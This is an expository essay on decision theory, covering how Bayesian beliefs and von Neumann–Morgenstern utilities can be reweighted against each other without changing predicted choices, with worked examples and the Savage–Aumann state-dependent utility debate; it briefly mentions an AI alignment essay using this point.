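# The interchangeability of Bayesian beliefs and von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, and what it means for attributing values to agents

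## What does it mean to describe an agent by its beliefs and its utilities?

Decision theory studies how an agent's choices depend on what it believes and what it wants. An agent is anything that chooses between options, usually a person but sometimes a firm or a computer program. The standard theory represents the agent's beliefs by probabilities and its values by numbers called utilities. A choice is rational in this theory if no other option has a higher probability-weighted average of utility. Theorists call the beliefs Bayesian, after the eighteenth-century mathematician Thomas Bayes, and the utilities von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, after John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who gave them a rigorous basis in 1944. Beliefs and utilities are to some degree interchangeable, because a theorist can often change the probabilities, change the utilities to compensate, and predict the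 same choices.

A woman can walk to work by a footbridge or a longer road, and this morning she takes the road. She may dislike the bridge, which is high and sways in the wind. Or she may like it well enough but think it is closed for repairs. Someone who knows only that she took the road cannot tell which explanation is right.

### States, acts and outcomes

The theory divides a decision into three parts, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines as follows. States are features of the world that the agent does not control and that affect how things turn out. Acts are the things the agent can do. Outcomes are what she gets from an act in a given state, and they are what she cares about for its own sake. The walk to work then looks like this:

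| | Bridge open | Bridge closed |
|---|---|---|
| Take the bridge | crosses the bridge | has to turn back |
| Take the road | long walk | long walk |

A probability function P gives each state a number between 0 and 1, and these numbers add up to 1. The number for a state is the agent's credence in it, that is, how strongly she believes that it obtains. A utility function U gives each outcome a number. The expected utility of an act is the utility of its outcome in each state, multiplied by the probability of that state and summed over all the states:

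EU(a) = Σ P(s) × U(o(a, s))

where o(a, s) is the outcome of act a in state s. One probability function together with one utility function makes a belief–utility pair. With some invented numbers, both explanations of the woman's walk become pairs of this kind:

| | P(open) | U(crosses) | U(turns back) | U(long walk) | EU(bridge) | EU(road) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She dislikes the bridge | 0.9 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
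| She thinks it is closed | 0.2 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 5 |

On either row the road has the higher expected utility, although the credences and the utilities are far apart.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The meaning of a utility of 5 or 10 is not obvious. Choosing tea over coffee shows that someone ranks tea higher, but not by how much. The textbook chapter *Preference* recounts how the economist Vilfredo Pareto and others concluded that economists should give up numerical utility and speak only of rankings. But rankings of outcomes are not enough for decisions under uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Suppose getting wet has utility 0, staying dry with an umbrella 5, and staying dry without one 10. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5, and leaving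 it has 4. If the three utilities are instead 2, 4 and 8, the outcomes keep their order, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 to 4. The better choice therefore depends on the distances between utilities as well as their order, so those distances must have a meaning.

Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later von Neumann and Morgenstern, used lotteries to measure how far apart outcomes lie on an agent's utility scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains the method with three holidays, of which the agent likes Amsterdam least, Bangkok better and Cardiff best. She compares a certain trip to Bangkok with a lottery between the other two, and the chance of Cardiff is varied until she is indifferent. If she is indifferent when that chance is 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on her scale. Its utility is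 then 0.75 if Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, or 4 if they are set at 1 and 5.

This method works only for an agent who already ranks lotteries by expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern found conditions on preference, known as axioms, that guarantee that she does:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, she finds C at least as good as A.
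- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if she finds B at least as good as A, she also finds a lottery with some chance of B, and otherwise C, at least as good as one with the same chance of A, and otherwise C.

A further technical assumption is that the agent treats a lottery whose prizes are other lotteries as equal to the simple lottery with the same final chances.

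The usual argument for transitivity is that an agent who violates it can trade A for B and B for C, then pay to exchange C for A, ending up where she began but with less money. Continuity looks doubtful when one of the outcomes is death, since many people say they would not accept any chance of dying for ten dollars. But according to the encyclopedia's entry, the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, which means accepting a small risk of death.

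Independence is the axiom people most famously break. In a version of a problem that the economist Maurice Allais devised in the 1950s, an official draws one of 100 numbered tickets. People choose between a certain $2,400 and a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. Many take the certain sum. They then choose again between the same options, except that tickets 35 to 100 now pay nothing under either. Many switch to the gamble. Independence rules out this switch because, in each choice, tickets 35 to 100 pay the same under both options. No utility function over these sums of money reproduces both choices. An agent can therefore be described as maximizing expected utility only if its preferences satisfy the axioms, and real people's preferences sometimes don't.

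If an agent satisfies the axioms, there is a utility function such that she prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. This function is unique up to a positive scale factor and an added constant: if U represents her preferences, any other function that does so has the form aU + b, with a greater than zero. The two holiday scales differ in this way, since the second is four times the first plus one. Choosing between them is like choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) proves both existence and uniqueness in Lean 4, a program that checks each step of a mathematical argument. The theorem is therefore secure, but what it implies about a particular agent is a separate question.

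It implies nothing about her beliefs. The lotteries come with stated probabilities, which von Neumann and Morgenstern treated as objective chances, like those of a fair coin. We can then infer the agent's utilities from her choices only if she believes the stated chances. *Preference* says explicitly that her credences have to match the objective probabilities. Suppose the organisers promise a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, but the agent privately thinks the draw is rigged and puts the chance at 1/2. If she is indifferent between that lottery and Bangkok, Bangkok is worth 0.5 to her. An experimenter who trusts the stated odds will record 0.75, mistaking her doubt about the draw for a stronger liking for Bangkok. Outside the laboratory, there are often no stated odds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of a mountaineer who must decide whether to try for a summit in uncertain weather.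 She may have good statistics for the region, but she still has to judge how well they apply to that day.

### Deriving probability from preference

Later theorists tried to recover the beliefs as well. In 1954, Leonard Savage began with acts that yield an outcome in each state, with no probabilities given, and inferred beliefs from bets. If an agent would rather win a prize when event E happens than the same prize when event F does, she presumably thinks E more likely. The woman on her way to work could choose between £20 if the bridge is open and £20 if a fair coin lands heads. She bets on the bridge if her credence that it is open is 0.9, and on the coin if it is 0.2. The inference assumes that £20 is worth as much to her with the bridge open as with it closed, and Savage needed axioms to guarantee something similar for every outcome and state.

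Savage proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy his axioms, they can be represented by a unique probability function and a utility function that is unique up to a scale factor and an added constant. Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann reached a similar result in 1963 with a shorter argument. In *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, Karni (2008) describes Savage's framework as having infinitely many states and arbitrary outcomes, and Anscombe and Aumann's as having finitely many states, with each act yielding a lottery in each state. The agent's preferences among lotteries with known chances fix the utilities, and its preferences about which lottery to receive in which state then fix the probabilities.

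A representation theorem is a proof that preferences obeying certain axioms can be described as expected-utility maximisation. Philosophers disagree about what such a description means. In *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, Easwaran (2014) contrasts two views. On what he calls the naive view, an agent has probabilities and utilities first, and they determine what she ought to prefer. On the orthodox view, preferences come first, and the probabilities and utilities are mathematical constructs that summarise them. The difference matters if more than one pair of probabilities and utilities fits the same preferences. At most one pair is correct on the naive view, but on the orthodox view it is much less clear that there is anything to be correct about beyond the preferences themselves.

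### What an observer has to go on

The standard rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence is Bayesian updating. The agent multiplies her prior probability for each state by the probability of the evidence given that state (the likelihood), then divides each product by the sum of all the products to get her new, or posterior, probabilities. In the Bayesian theory that Karni sets out, new information changes an agent's behaviour by changing her beliefs, while her tastes stay the same. An observer may therefore be able to distinguish two pairs of beliefs and utilities that imply the same choice today, because they may imply different choices once the agent has learned something.

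How much an observer can infer depends on which behaviour she observes. A single choice, such as the walk by the road this morning, is the weakest evidence. *Preference* gives a similar example, in which someone takes an apple over a banana because he falsely believes the banana is wax. His choice does not show that he likes apples better than bananas. It does not even show a preference, since an indifferent person also has to pick something.

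A policy is much more informative because it specifies what the agent does in every situation she meets, including after each piece of evidence. Karni builds his theory on such plans, which he calls strategies. A strategy contains one instruction for each possible observation and one for the case where nothing new is observed. For example, a patient's strategy might specify which diet he will follow and which insurance he will buy for each possible result of a cholesterol test.

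The two accounts of the walk to work imply different policies. Suppose a cyclist comes off the bridge as the woman approaches the river, which has a probability of 0.5 if the bridge is open and 0.05 if it is closed (some cyclists ignore barriers). If her prior for an open bridge was 0.2, her posterior is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.04), or about 0.71. The bridge then has an expected utility of about 7.1, against 5 for the road, so she crosses. If instead she dislikes the bridge and was already 90 per cent sure it was open, the cyclist raises her credence to about 0.99, but the bridge is still worth only about 2 to her, so she keeps to the road. An observer who knows what she does on mornings with and without a cyclist can therefore reject one of these two pairs of beliefs and utilities, though more than one pair may still fit her policy.

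The richest data are a full ranking of all conceivable acts, including acts that nobody could perform. Savage's theorem needs such a ranking because it counts every assignment of outcomes to states as an act. The walk to work has two states and three outcomes, which makes nine acts, and the woman can perform only two of them. In one of the other seven, she crosses the bridge whether it is open or closed. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on decision theory gives a similar example, an act that results in a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains.

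No observer could learn such a ranking by watching people, and asking them raises other problems. *Preference* imagines offering someone a lottery between peace in Syria and the ability to play the piano. To take the offer seriously, she would have to change many of her beliefs, including her beliefs about who was making it, and her answer would reflect the new beliefs instead of the ones the question was meant to measure. So when a theorem concludes that preferences determine beliefs, it is worth checking which of these kinds of data its proof assumes.

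Some writers call beliefs and utilities dual, meaning that a change in one can offset a change in the other. This is looser than mathematical duality, as in linear programming, where a theorem relates each problem to a specific partner problem.

In a 2024 essay, Jessica Taylor, who writes on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), used this exchangeability to argue against the thesis that almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence. Her argument starts from an ideal agent that computes every expected utility exactly, which no real agent can do in a complicated world. If several belief–utility pairs fit the ideal agent, do several also fit an agent with limited time, memory and computing power? If so, what would that imply about the limited agent's goals?

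## How can different beliefs and utilities produce the same choices?

The two explanations of the woman's walk to work predict the same choice on an ordinary morning, but different choices when a cyclist comes off the bridge. Other belief–utility pairs predict the same choice in every situation the agent could face. A theorist can build such pairs by reweighting, which means raising the agent's credence in some world (or state) and scaling down her utilities in that world to match.

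### The derivation

Take an agent with a probability function P and a utility function U. With w for a world, the expected utility of an act a is Σ P(w) × U(o(a, w)), as before. Now choose a number c(w) for each world. Any numbers will do, as long as they are all greater than zero. The products P(w)c(w) may not add up to 1, so call their sum Z and divide each of them by it:

P′(w) = P(w)c(w) / Z, where Z = Σ P(w)c(w)

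P′ is a proper probability function, since none of its values is negative and they add up to 1. Then divide the utilities in each world by that world's factor:

U′(o, w) = U(o) / c(w)

An agent with beliefs P′ and utilities U′ values act a at

EU′(a) = Σ P′(w) × U′(o(a, w), w)

= Σ [P(w)c(w) / Z] × [U(o(a, w)) / c(w)]

= (1/Z) × Σ P(w) × U(o(a, w))

= EU(a) / Z

In the second line, c(w) appears in both the numerator and the denominator of each term, so it cancels. Z is the same for every world and every act, so it can be factored out of the sum. Each act's new expected utility is therefore its old one divided by Z, and because Z is positive, the ranking of the acts doesn't change.

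Economists often choose the new beliefs first and then work out the factors. Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, takes an agent who gives every state positive probability, picks any other belief that does the same, and multiplies the utilities in each state by the old probability divided by the new one. This is the same as setting c(w) = P′(w)/P(w), so Z is 1 and the expected utilities do not change. Tsakas concludes that if utility may vary with the state, even an agent's complete preferences over acts do not reveal her beliefs. Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, points out that a theorist could assign the same prior, such as one that makes every state equally likely, to all agents who satisfy Savage's axioms, even though the agents behave differently.

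### A worked example

Suppose an agent thinks the probability of rain is 0.2. Carrying an umbrella has a utility of 6 for her whether or not it rains. Leaving it at home has a utility of 0 if it rains and 10 if it doesn't. The expected utility is 8 for leaving it and 6 for carrying it, so she leaves it.

A theorist who wants to describe her as thinking rain has a probability of 0.5 needs a factor of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for rain and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for dry weather:

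| | P(rain) | Carry, rain | Carry, dry | Leave, rain | Leave, dry | EU(carry) | EU(leave) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair | 0.2 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Reweighted pair | 0.5 | 2.4 | 9.6 | 0 | 16 | 6 | 8 |

In the second row, she thinks rain is more likely but cares less about what happens to her when it rains. The products of probability and utility are the same in both rows. For example, rain contributes 1.2 to the expected utility of carrying the umbrella, as 0.2 × 6 in the first row and 0.5 × 2.4 in the second. Baccelli, referring to the decision theorist Robert Nau, notes that preferences over acts determine these products, up to the usual choice of scale and zero point. The same preferences are compatible with different ways of splitting each product into a probability and a utility.

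A good deal of information about her utilities survives. On the original scale, carrying the umbrella is worth 6, which is 60 per cent of the way from the worst outcome, at 0, to the best, at 10. In the dry world it is now worth 9.6 on a scale from 0 to 16, which is again 60 per cent. In the rainy world it is worth 2.4, and an outcome that was worth 10 would now be worth 4, so the proportion is the same. Only the exchange rate between worlds has changed. Baccelli sees an asymmetry: her choices reveal almost nothing about her beliefs, but in each world that matters to her they still reveal how she ranks outcomes, how she compares the differences between them and how averse to risk she is. For most decision theorists, he says, measuring utility involves nothing more. But these measurements do not show whether she cares more about what happens in one world than in another.

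A more general form of reweighting also adds a constant k(w) to all the utilities in each world:

U′(o, w) = U(o) / c(w) + k(w)

This changes the expected utility of every act by the same amount, Σ P′(w)k(w). Suppose the agent on the second row also gets 100 units of utility from any dry day, whatever she does. Her expected utilities become 56 for carrying the umbrella and 58 for leaving it, so she still leaves it at home. We cannot tell from her choices whether she enjoys dry days for their own sake, because nothing she can do makes the day dry.

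### Stakes that differ between worlds

People often have more at stake in one world than in another, as with the reweighted utilities in the umbrella example. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, describes a woman whose husband is paralysed by Guillain–Barré syndrome, a neurological condition, and may or may not recover within a year. An insurer offers her a policy that pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed, and the most she will pay for it is $10,000. At that price she loses $10,000 if he recovers and gains $90,000 if he does not.

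If a dollar is worth the same to her in both cases, she must think recovery nine times as likely as continued paralysis, which makes her credence in it 90 per cent. But she may value money more if he recovers, because they could then spend it together. Assuming, as Tsakas does, that in each case every extra dollar is worth as much to her as the last, all of these descriptions fit:

| Her credence that he recovers | Value of a dollar if he recovers, compared with a dollar if he does not |
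|---|---|
| 90% | the same |
| 50% | 9 times as much |
| 10% | 81 times as much |

All three rows predict that she will refuse the policy at any price above $10,000, but the differences between them matter to anyone who wants to use her opinion. Tsakas imagines that the husband's employer will extend his contract only if the chance of recovery is above 80 per cent, and relies on the wife's judgement of it. If her real credence is 10 per cent and the employer infers 90 per cent from her insurance decision, he will extend the contract by mistake. Most people would find a ratio of 81 too hard to believe, but they would be relying on what they know about human beings, since her choices between insurance policies provide no evidence against it.

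### Taylor's version

Taylor's essay, *The Obliqueness Thesis*, uses a particularly simple set of factors. It starts with an arbitrary predicate e, which is a condition that each world either meets or fails to meet, such as "it is raining". The expression [e(w)] equals 1 if world w meets the condition and 0 if it does not. The factor for each world is 1 + [e(w)], so it is 2 where e is true and 1 where it is false:

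P′(w) = P(w)(1 + [e(w)]) / Z, where Z = Σ P(w)(1 + [e(w)])

U′ = U(o) / (1 + [e(w)])

Z is the sum of the worlds' original probabilities, with the worlds where e is true counted twice, so it equals 1 plus the original probability of e. The rest of the derivation is unchanged, so the second agent chooses the same act as the first.

If e is "it is raining" in the umbrella example, Z is 1.2 and the probability of rain rises from 0.2 to 0.4/1.2, or one third. Carrying the umbrella is now worth 3 in rain and 6 in dry weather, while leaving it is still worth 0 and 10. The expected utilities are 5 and about 6.7, which are the original 6 and 8 divided by 1.2. Each use of the predicate doubles the odds of rain, so a second use raises the probability from one third to one half. This gives the reweighted pair in the umbrella table, with every utility divided by 1.6.

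The predicate can be unrelated to the decision. A theorist could double the agent's odds that the number of stars is even, halve her utilities in all the worlds where it is, and predict the same choice about the umbrella. Taylor credits the general idea to Abram Demski, another AI alignment researcher, and uses it to argue that more than one combination of beliefs and values validly describes the same behaviour. For an agent that maximises expected utility exactly, one alternative pair is enough to show this.

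### The conditions for reweighting

All the factors have to be positive. A factor of zero for rain would give rain no probability and require the theorist to divide by zero. If some factors were positive and others negative, some worlds would get negative probabilities. If all the factors were negative, the probabilities would still be positive, because the minus signs in P(w)c(w) and Z cancel, but every utility would change sign and the agent's preferences would reverse.

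Reweighting also cannot give a positive probability to a world that had zero probability, since zero multiplied by any factor is still zero. Baccelli shows that a theorist can get around this. Suppose the agent in the umbrella example gives hail zero probability. The theorist can instead describe her as giving hail a probability of 0.1 but not caring what happens to her if it hails, so that every outcome has the same utility there. Her preferences are the same under both descriptions, because she ignores hail in both. But if her preferences depend on what happens in some world, every description of her must give that world a positive probability.

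The new utility function must depend on the world as well as the outcome. Carrying an umbrella was worth 6 in any weather under the original function, but under the new one it is worth 2.4 in rain and 9.6 on a dry day. Taylor writes the new utility as U′(o), as if it depended on the outcome alone, although its formula contains w. This is correct only if the outcome determines whether e is true. A theorist can ensure this by describing outcomes in more detail, so that carrying an umbrella in the rain and carrying one on a dry day count as different outcomes. Whether utility may depend on the world is disputed, and Savage's theorem yields a unique probability function only on the assumption that it does not.

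Finally, the agent must think that her act makes no difference to which world she is in. Suppose she is superstitious, and thinks rain has a probability of 0.3 if she leaves the umbrella at home but only 0.2 if she carries it. With the original utilities, leaving it has an expected utility of 7 and carrying it has 6. Now apply a factor of 4 to rain and 1 to dry weather. Z is 1.9 if she leaves the umbrella and 1.6 if she carries it, so the two expected utilities are divided by different numbers. They become about 3.68 for leaving it and 3.75 for carrying it, so she now chooses to carry it.

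The theorist can restore the match by letting her utilities depend on the act too. Indeed, Baccelli finds that an ordinary agent, whose beliefs and utilities do not depend on the act, can have an equivalent description on which both do. His example has three states with probabilities 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5, and an agent whose utility equals the amount she receives. One act pays 49, 25 or 1, depending on the state, and is worth as much to her as 25 for certain. Another pays 2, 2 or 32 and is worth 8 for certain. The values of both acts stay the same under this description:

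| Payoffs | Probabilities if she chooses this act | Utility of an amount x | Expected utility | Equivalent certain amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49, 25, 1 | 12/35, 17/35, 6/35 | √x | 5 | 25 |
| 2, 2, 32 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | log₂ x | 3 | 8 |

One interpretation is that the agent can improve her chances by making an effort, as a manager can make higher profits more likely, but that the effort lowers her utility. If the two effects exactly offset each other, an observer cannot detect either from her choices. Descriptions of this kind remove the asymmetry between beliefs and desires, because they can give her a different attitude to risk for each act.

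### One choice and a full ranking

An observer who has seen only one choice can sometimes attribute different beliefs to the agent without changing her utilities. With the original utilities in the umbrella example, leaving the umbrella at home is better whenever the probability of rain is below 0.4, so a credence of 0.3 fits her choice as well as 0.2 does.

These two credences predict different choices once she has more options. Suppose she could also wear a light raincoat, worth 3 in rain and 9 on a dry day. If her credence in rain is 0.2, the raincoat has an expected utility of 7.8 and going without either has 8, so she wears neither. If it is 0.3, the raincoat has 7.2 and going without has 7, so she wears the raincoat. The reweighted pair with a credence of 0.5 gives the raincoat utilities of 1.2 and 14.4, which average 7.8, as in the original. An observer who knows her full ranking of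 acts can still attribute different credences to her, but must then change her utilities by the matching factors, apart from the choice of scale and the added constants. A single choice requires only that the chosen act be at least as good as the alternatives.

Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, gives an example from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the other player refuses, both get nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimental economists have taken this as evidence that people value fairness. Manski considers proposers with two possible utility functions. A selfish proposer cares only about her own payoff, while a fair-minded one maximises the two players' payoffs multiplied together. He combines each with three possible beliefs about how the chance of acceptance depends on the offer. With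 $120 to divide, the six types make these offers:

| Belief about the chance of acceptance | Selfish proposer offers | Fair-minded proposer offers |
|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily from 1/2 for an offer of nothing to 1 for an offer of half | $30 | $60 |
| Equals the offer divided by what the proposer keeps, up to 1 for an offer of half | $60 | $60 |
| Rises steadily from 0 for an offer of nothing to 1 for an offer of everything | $60 | $80 |

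Four of the six types offer exactly half, and two of those four are selfish, so the offer does not show whether a proposer values fairness. But the four types' beliefs and utilities are not equivalent pairs. If the other player could not refuse, the selfish proposers would keep all $120 and the fair-minded ones would still give away $60. Proposers whose beliefs and utilities were reweighted versions of each other's would make the same choice in that game too.

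Economists rarely see one person choose in many different settings, so the more practical methods Manski describes use a sample of people who each make one choice. Researchers then usually assume that people's expectations are correct and infer their preferences on that basis. These inferences can be badly wrong. In earlier work on education, Manski found that if young people ignore their own ability when they estimate what schooling will earn them, a researcher who assumes that they consider it may conclude that they do not care about the earnings.

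## Do the standard axioms single out one set of beliefs?

The theorems of Savage and of Anscombe and Aumann each yield a unique probability function, but the uniqueness depends on choosing to describe the agent with a utility function that gives each prize the same number in every state. Without that choice, the probabilities could be reweighted. Both theorems require the agent to rank prizes in the same order in every state, but she can do that and still care much more about all of them in one state than in another.

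### Mr Smith's bets

Aumann raised the problem in 1971, in a letter that the economist Jacques Drèze later published as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987). His example was a man whose wife is gravely ill. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) develops it in detail. Mrs Smith needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. Her husband is a surgeon who knows the procedure, so she asks a decision theorist to infer his opinion of her chances from his bets. He has a definite credence that she will live, but money may not be worth the same to him if she dies, because his life will be very different.

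Two of Savage's axioms rule out some ways this could happen. Savage's third axiom, P3, requires an agent who prefers one prize to another to keep that preference when she considers only the states in a given event, unless she gives that event no weight. Karni and Schmeidler (1991) mention an everyday violation in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*. Someone strolling in the park may prefer having an umbrella if it rains and not having one if the sun shines.

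Mr Smith violates P3 if his wife's death would lead him to give up worldly things and prefer less money to more. In Baccelli's version, he gives her death a probability of 1/3, and each unit of money would have a utility of −1 for him if she died. A bet that pays one unit if she dies therefore has an expected utility of −1/3. He prefers a bet on an impossible event, which never pays and so has an expected utility of 0. A theorist who reads beliefs directly from bets would conclude that Mr Smith considers the impossible event more likely than his wife's death.

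The fourth axiom, P4, concerns the size of the prize. If an agent would rather bet on one event than on another when the prize is large, she must have the same preference when it is small. Suppose that Mr Smith gives survival and death a probability of 1/2 each, and that an amount x has a utility of x if his wife lives but only √x if she dies, because without her he would be more cautious. Take also a narrower event with a probability of 1/10 that is possible only if she lives, say that she lives and goes home within a week. His bets then have these expected utilities:

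| Prize | Bet on her going home within a week | Bet on her death |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 × 100 = 10 | 0.5 × √100 = 5 |
| 9 | 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 | 0.5 × √9 = 1.5 |

With a prize of 100, he bets on her going home early, and with a prize of 9, he bets on her death. His bets therefore don't consistently show which he thinks more likely, although his credences never change. Baccelli points out that becoming more cautious after a bereavement is not irrational. P4 makes it possible to measure beliefs, but it is hard to defend as a condition that every rational agent must meet. Bruno de Finetti, who inferred beliefs from bets before Savage did, could apply his method only to people who are neutral about risk. Savage's method works for any attitude to risk, as long as the agent has the same one in every state.

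### Equal rankings on unequal scales

If Mr Smith satisfies both axioms, he orders prizes the same way whether his wife lives or dies, and is equally averse to risk in both cases. So his utility function in one state must be a positive multiple of his utility function in the other, plus a constant. Anscombe and Aumann reach the same conclusion with a single axiom because their prizes are lotteries. Wakker and Zank (1999), in *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space*, explain that if two utility functions rank every lottery alike by expected utility, they can differ only in scale and an added constant. In Savage's framework, P3 secures only the common order, and P4 provides most of what else is needed.

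Neither axiom fixes the multiple. Suppose Mr Smith still thinks that survival and death are equally likely, and that any sum of money would be worth exactly half as much to him if his wife died. He prefers more money to less in either case, so he satisfies P3. The halving applies to large and small prizes alike, so the size of the prize never affects which event he bets on, and he satisfies P4. He is indifferent between £100 if she lives and £200 if she dies. A theorist who assumes that a pound has the same value to him in both cases will conclude that his credence in her survival is 2/3. His wife will then decide about the operation using 2/3, although his actual credence is 1/2.

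Stricter axioms of the same kind would not prevent the mistake. These axioms are conditions on preferences between acts, and the two descriptions of Mr Smith imply exactly the same preferences, so either both descriptions satisfy an axiom or neither does. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, therefore argues that choosing the description with constant utility requires an assumption about the agent that her behaviour gives no evidence for. Karni calls this assumption a convention and objects that no observation of choices could refute it.

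Frank Ramsey's earlier method has the same weakness. Ramsey started from an event that the agent does not care about for its own sake and to which she gives a probability of 1/2. Some of his followers identify such an event by her choices. They look for an event where, for any two prizes, she is indifferent between getting the first if the event happens and the second if it does not, and getting them the other way round. But as Baccelli shows, she would have the same indifferences if she gave the event a probability of 1/3 and every prize were worth twice as much to her when it happened.

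A prize may even have no value in one state, like the outcomes in hail in the umbrella example. Baccelli imagines a foreigner who asks a local expert to predict an election. The expert believes that a certain candidate will win, but she thinks his victory would be such a disaster that she would not care about money afterwards, so she will pay nothing for a bet on him. Her bets still fit the axioms, and the foreigner, judging by them, will conclude that the candidate has no chance.

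Karni describes a problem for insurers, who often need to predict how a client will respond to new information. An insurer may describe a client's present preferences correctly and still attribute the wrong beliefs and utilities to him. If the client can affect his own risk, for instance by taking precautions, the insurer may then wrongly predict his preferences after he receives new information. The client may accept a revised policy but have too little reason to take the precautions on which its price depends.

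### Dollars and yen

The problem also arises in circumstances more ordinary than Mr Smith's bereavement. In 1990, Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane produced it with only two currencies. Their agent considers three states, exactly one of which will occur. A dollar buys 100 yen in the first, 125 in the second and 150 in the third. She values money in proportion to its amount, and she can exchange one currency for the other at whatever rate holds.

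She first considers three bets, each of which pays one dollar in a different state and nothing in the other two. She is indifferent among them. If a dollar is worth the same to her in every state, she must give each state a probability of 1/3.

Now the bets pay one yen instead. A yen buys a whole cent in the first state but only two thirds of a cent in the third, so she prefers the yen bet on the first state. To make her indifferent, the bets would have to pay 100 yen in the first state, 125 in the second or 150 in the third. If a yen is worth the same to her in every state, her probabilities must be proportional to 1/100, 1/125 and 1/150, or 15 to 12 to 10. Dividing by their sum, 37, gives the last column:

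| State | Yen to the dollar | Value of one yen | Probability if the dollar is constant | Probability if the yen is constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 1 cent | 0.3333 | 0.4054 |
| Second | 125 | 0.8 cents | 0.3333 | 0.3243 |
| Third | 150 | 0.67 cents | 0.3333 | 0.2703 |

The agent's preferences are the same in both sets of bets, and both columns predict the same choice between any two bets, even if one pays in dollars and the other in yen. Suppose she can have one dollar in the third state or 110 yen in the first. If the dollar's value is constant across states, these bets are worth 0.333 and 0.367 dollars to her. If the yen's value is constant, they are worth 40.5 and 44.6 yen. Either way, the second bet is worth 10 per cent more. Her preferences satisfy Anscombe and Aumann's axioms whether a theorist counts in dollars or in yen, and each way of counting yields a probability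 function that is unique in the sense of their theorem.

The two currencies cannot both have a constant value, because the exchange rate between them varies. An American might naturally treat the dollar as constant, and someone in Japan might treat the yen that way. Possibly neither is constant, since shop prices may also differ between the states. A theorist could even count in units of an asset worth six dollars in the first state, three in the second and one in the third. The agent's bets would then seem to show probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With a suitable asset, any three positive probabilities that add up to 1 are possible.

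### Savage's reply

Savage answered Aumann later that month. He accepted that the difficulty was serious, and said he would live with it until somebody found something better. But he also thought that a careful choice of consequences could often avoid it. For Savage, a consequence was a state of the person, meaning everything that matters to her about how things turn out. A sum of money is at most part of a consequence. Receiving £100 while his wife is alive and receiving £100 as a widower are then different consequences for Mr Smith, and they need not have the same utility. More generally, a theorist could keep describing each prize in more detail until its value no longer depended on the state of the world.

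This creates a problem for Savage's theorem, which requires the agent to rank every possible assignment of consequences to states. If "£100 as a widower" is a consequence, some acts will give it to Mr Smith in the state where his wife survives. Savage accepted such acts. He told Aumann that he could imagine Mrs Smith dying in the medical sense and still coming back to her husband in good health. But Mr Smith probably doesn't have settled preferences about such prospects.

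Even with such preferences, the theorist would have to know when to stop adding detail. The dollar–yen agent's bets are equally consistent with a constant dollar and a constant yen, so he cannot tell from them under which description the prizes have constant value. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane reply to proposals of this kind that nobody can express the constancy of utility in terms of bets, and Baccelli endorses their reply. A theorist who redescribes the prizes must therefore already have judged how much they are worth to the agent in different states. If he knew that, he could have worked out her credences from the original bets.

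Savage had come close to the same problem in 1954. Nobody can consider every detail of the future when making a decision, so people use simplified models, which he called small worlds. Someone deciding whether to buy a car may treat owning it as a consequence with a fixed value, although its value to her will depend on the price of petrol, how often it breaks down and much else. In a more detailed model, owning the car is a gamble. Savage found that preferences in a small world can satisfy all his axioms and still yield probabilities that disagree with those from the more detailed model.

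He attributed the disagreement to the simplification. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane argued that it is another case of the currency problem. A prize of one yen is a fixed consequence in a model that contains only yen, but in a model with dollars it becomes a gamble that pays 1, 0.8 or 0.67 cents. The two models give different probabilities because they treat different things as constant in value. If they are right, a more detailed model may not correct the error, because its consequences may also vary in value.

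### Theories that leave belief and utility unseparated

The statistician Herman Rubin proposed in 1987 that decision theorists should stop trying to separate beliefs from utilities. Wechsler (1991) describes Rubin's axioms in *Rationality in Rubin's Sense*. Rubin started from a rule that specifies which action the agent would choose from any available set, rather than from a ranking of acts. He allowed the agent to choose at random, for instance by spinning a wheel.

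His first axiom requires her to choose something from any set of one, two or three actions. Under the second, if some options disappear and the ones she chose remain, her choice does not change. The third, which Rubin named "nature isn't against you", requires that if a random process will decide which of several problems she faces, she make her choice in each one independently of the others. Two technical axioms deal with infinite sets and continuity. Together, the five axioms imply that in any known state the agent chooses as if she had a utility function, which is unique up to scale and an added constant.

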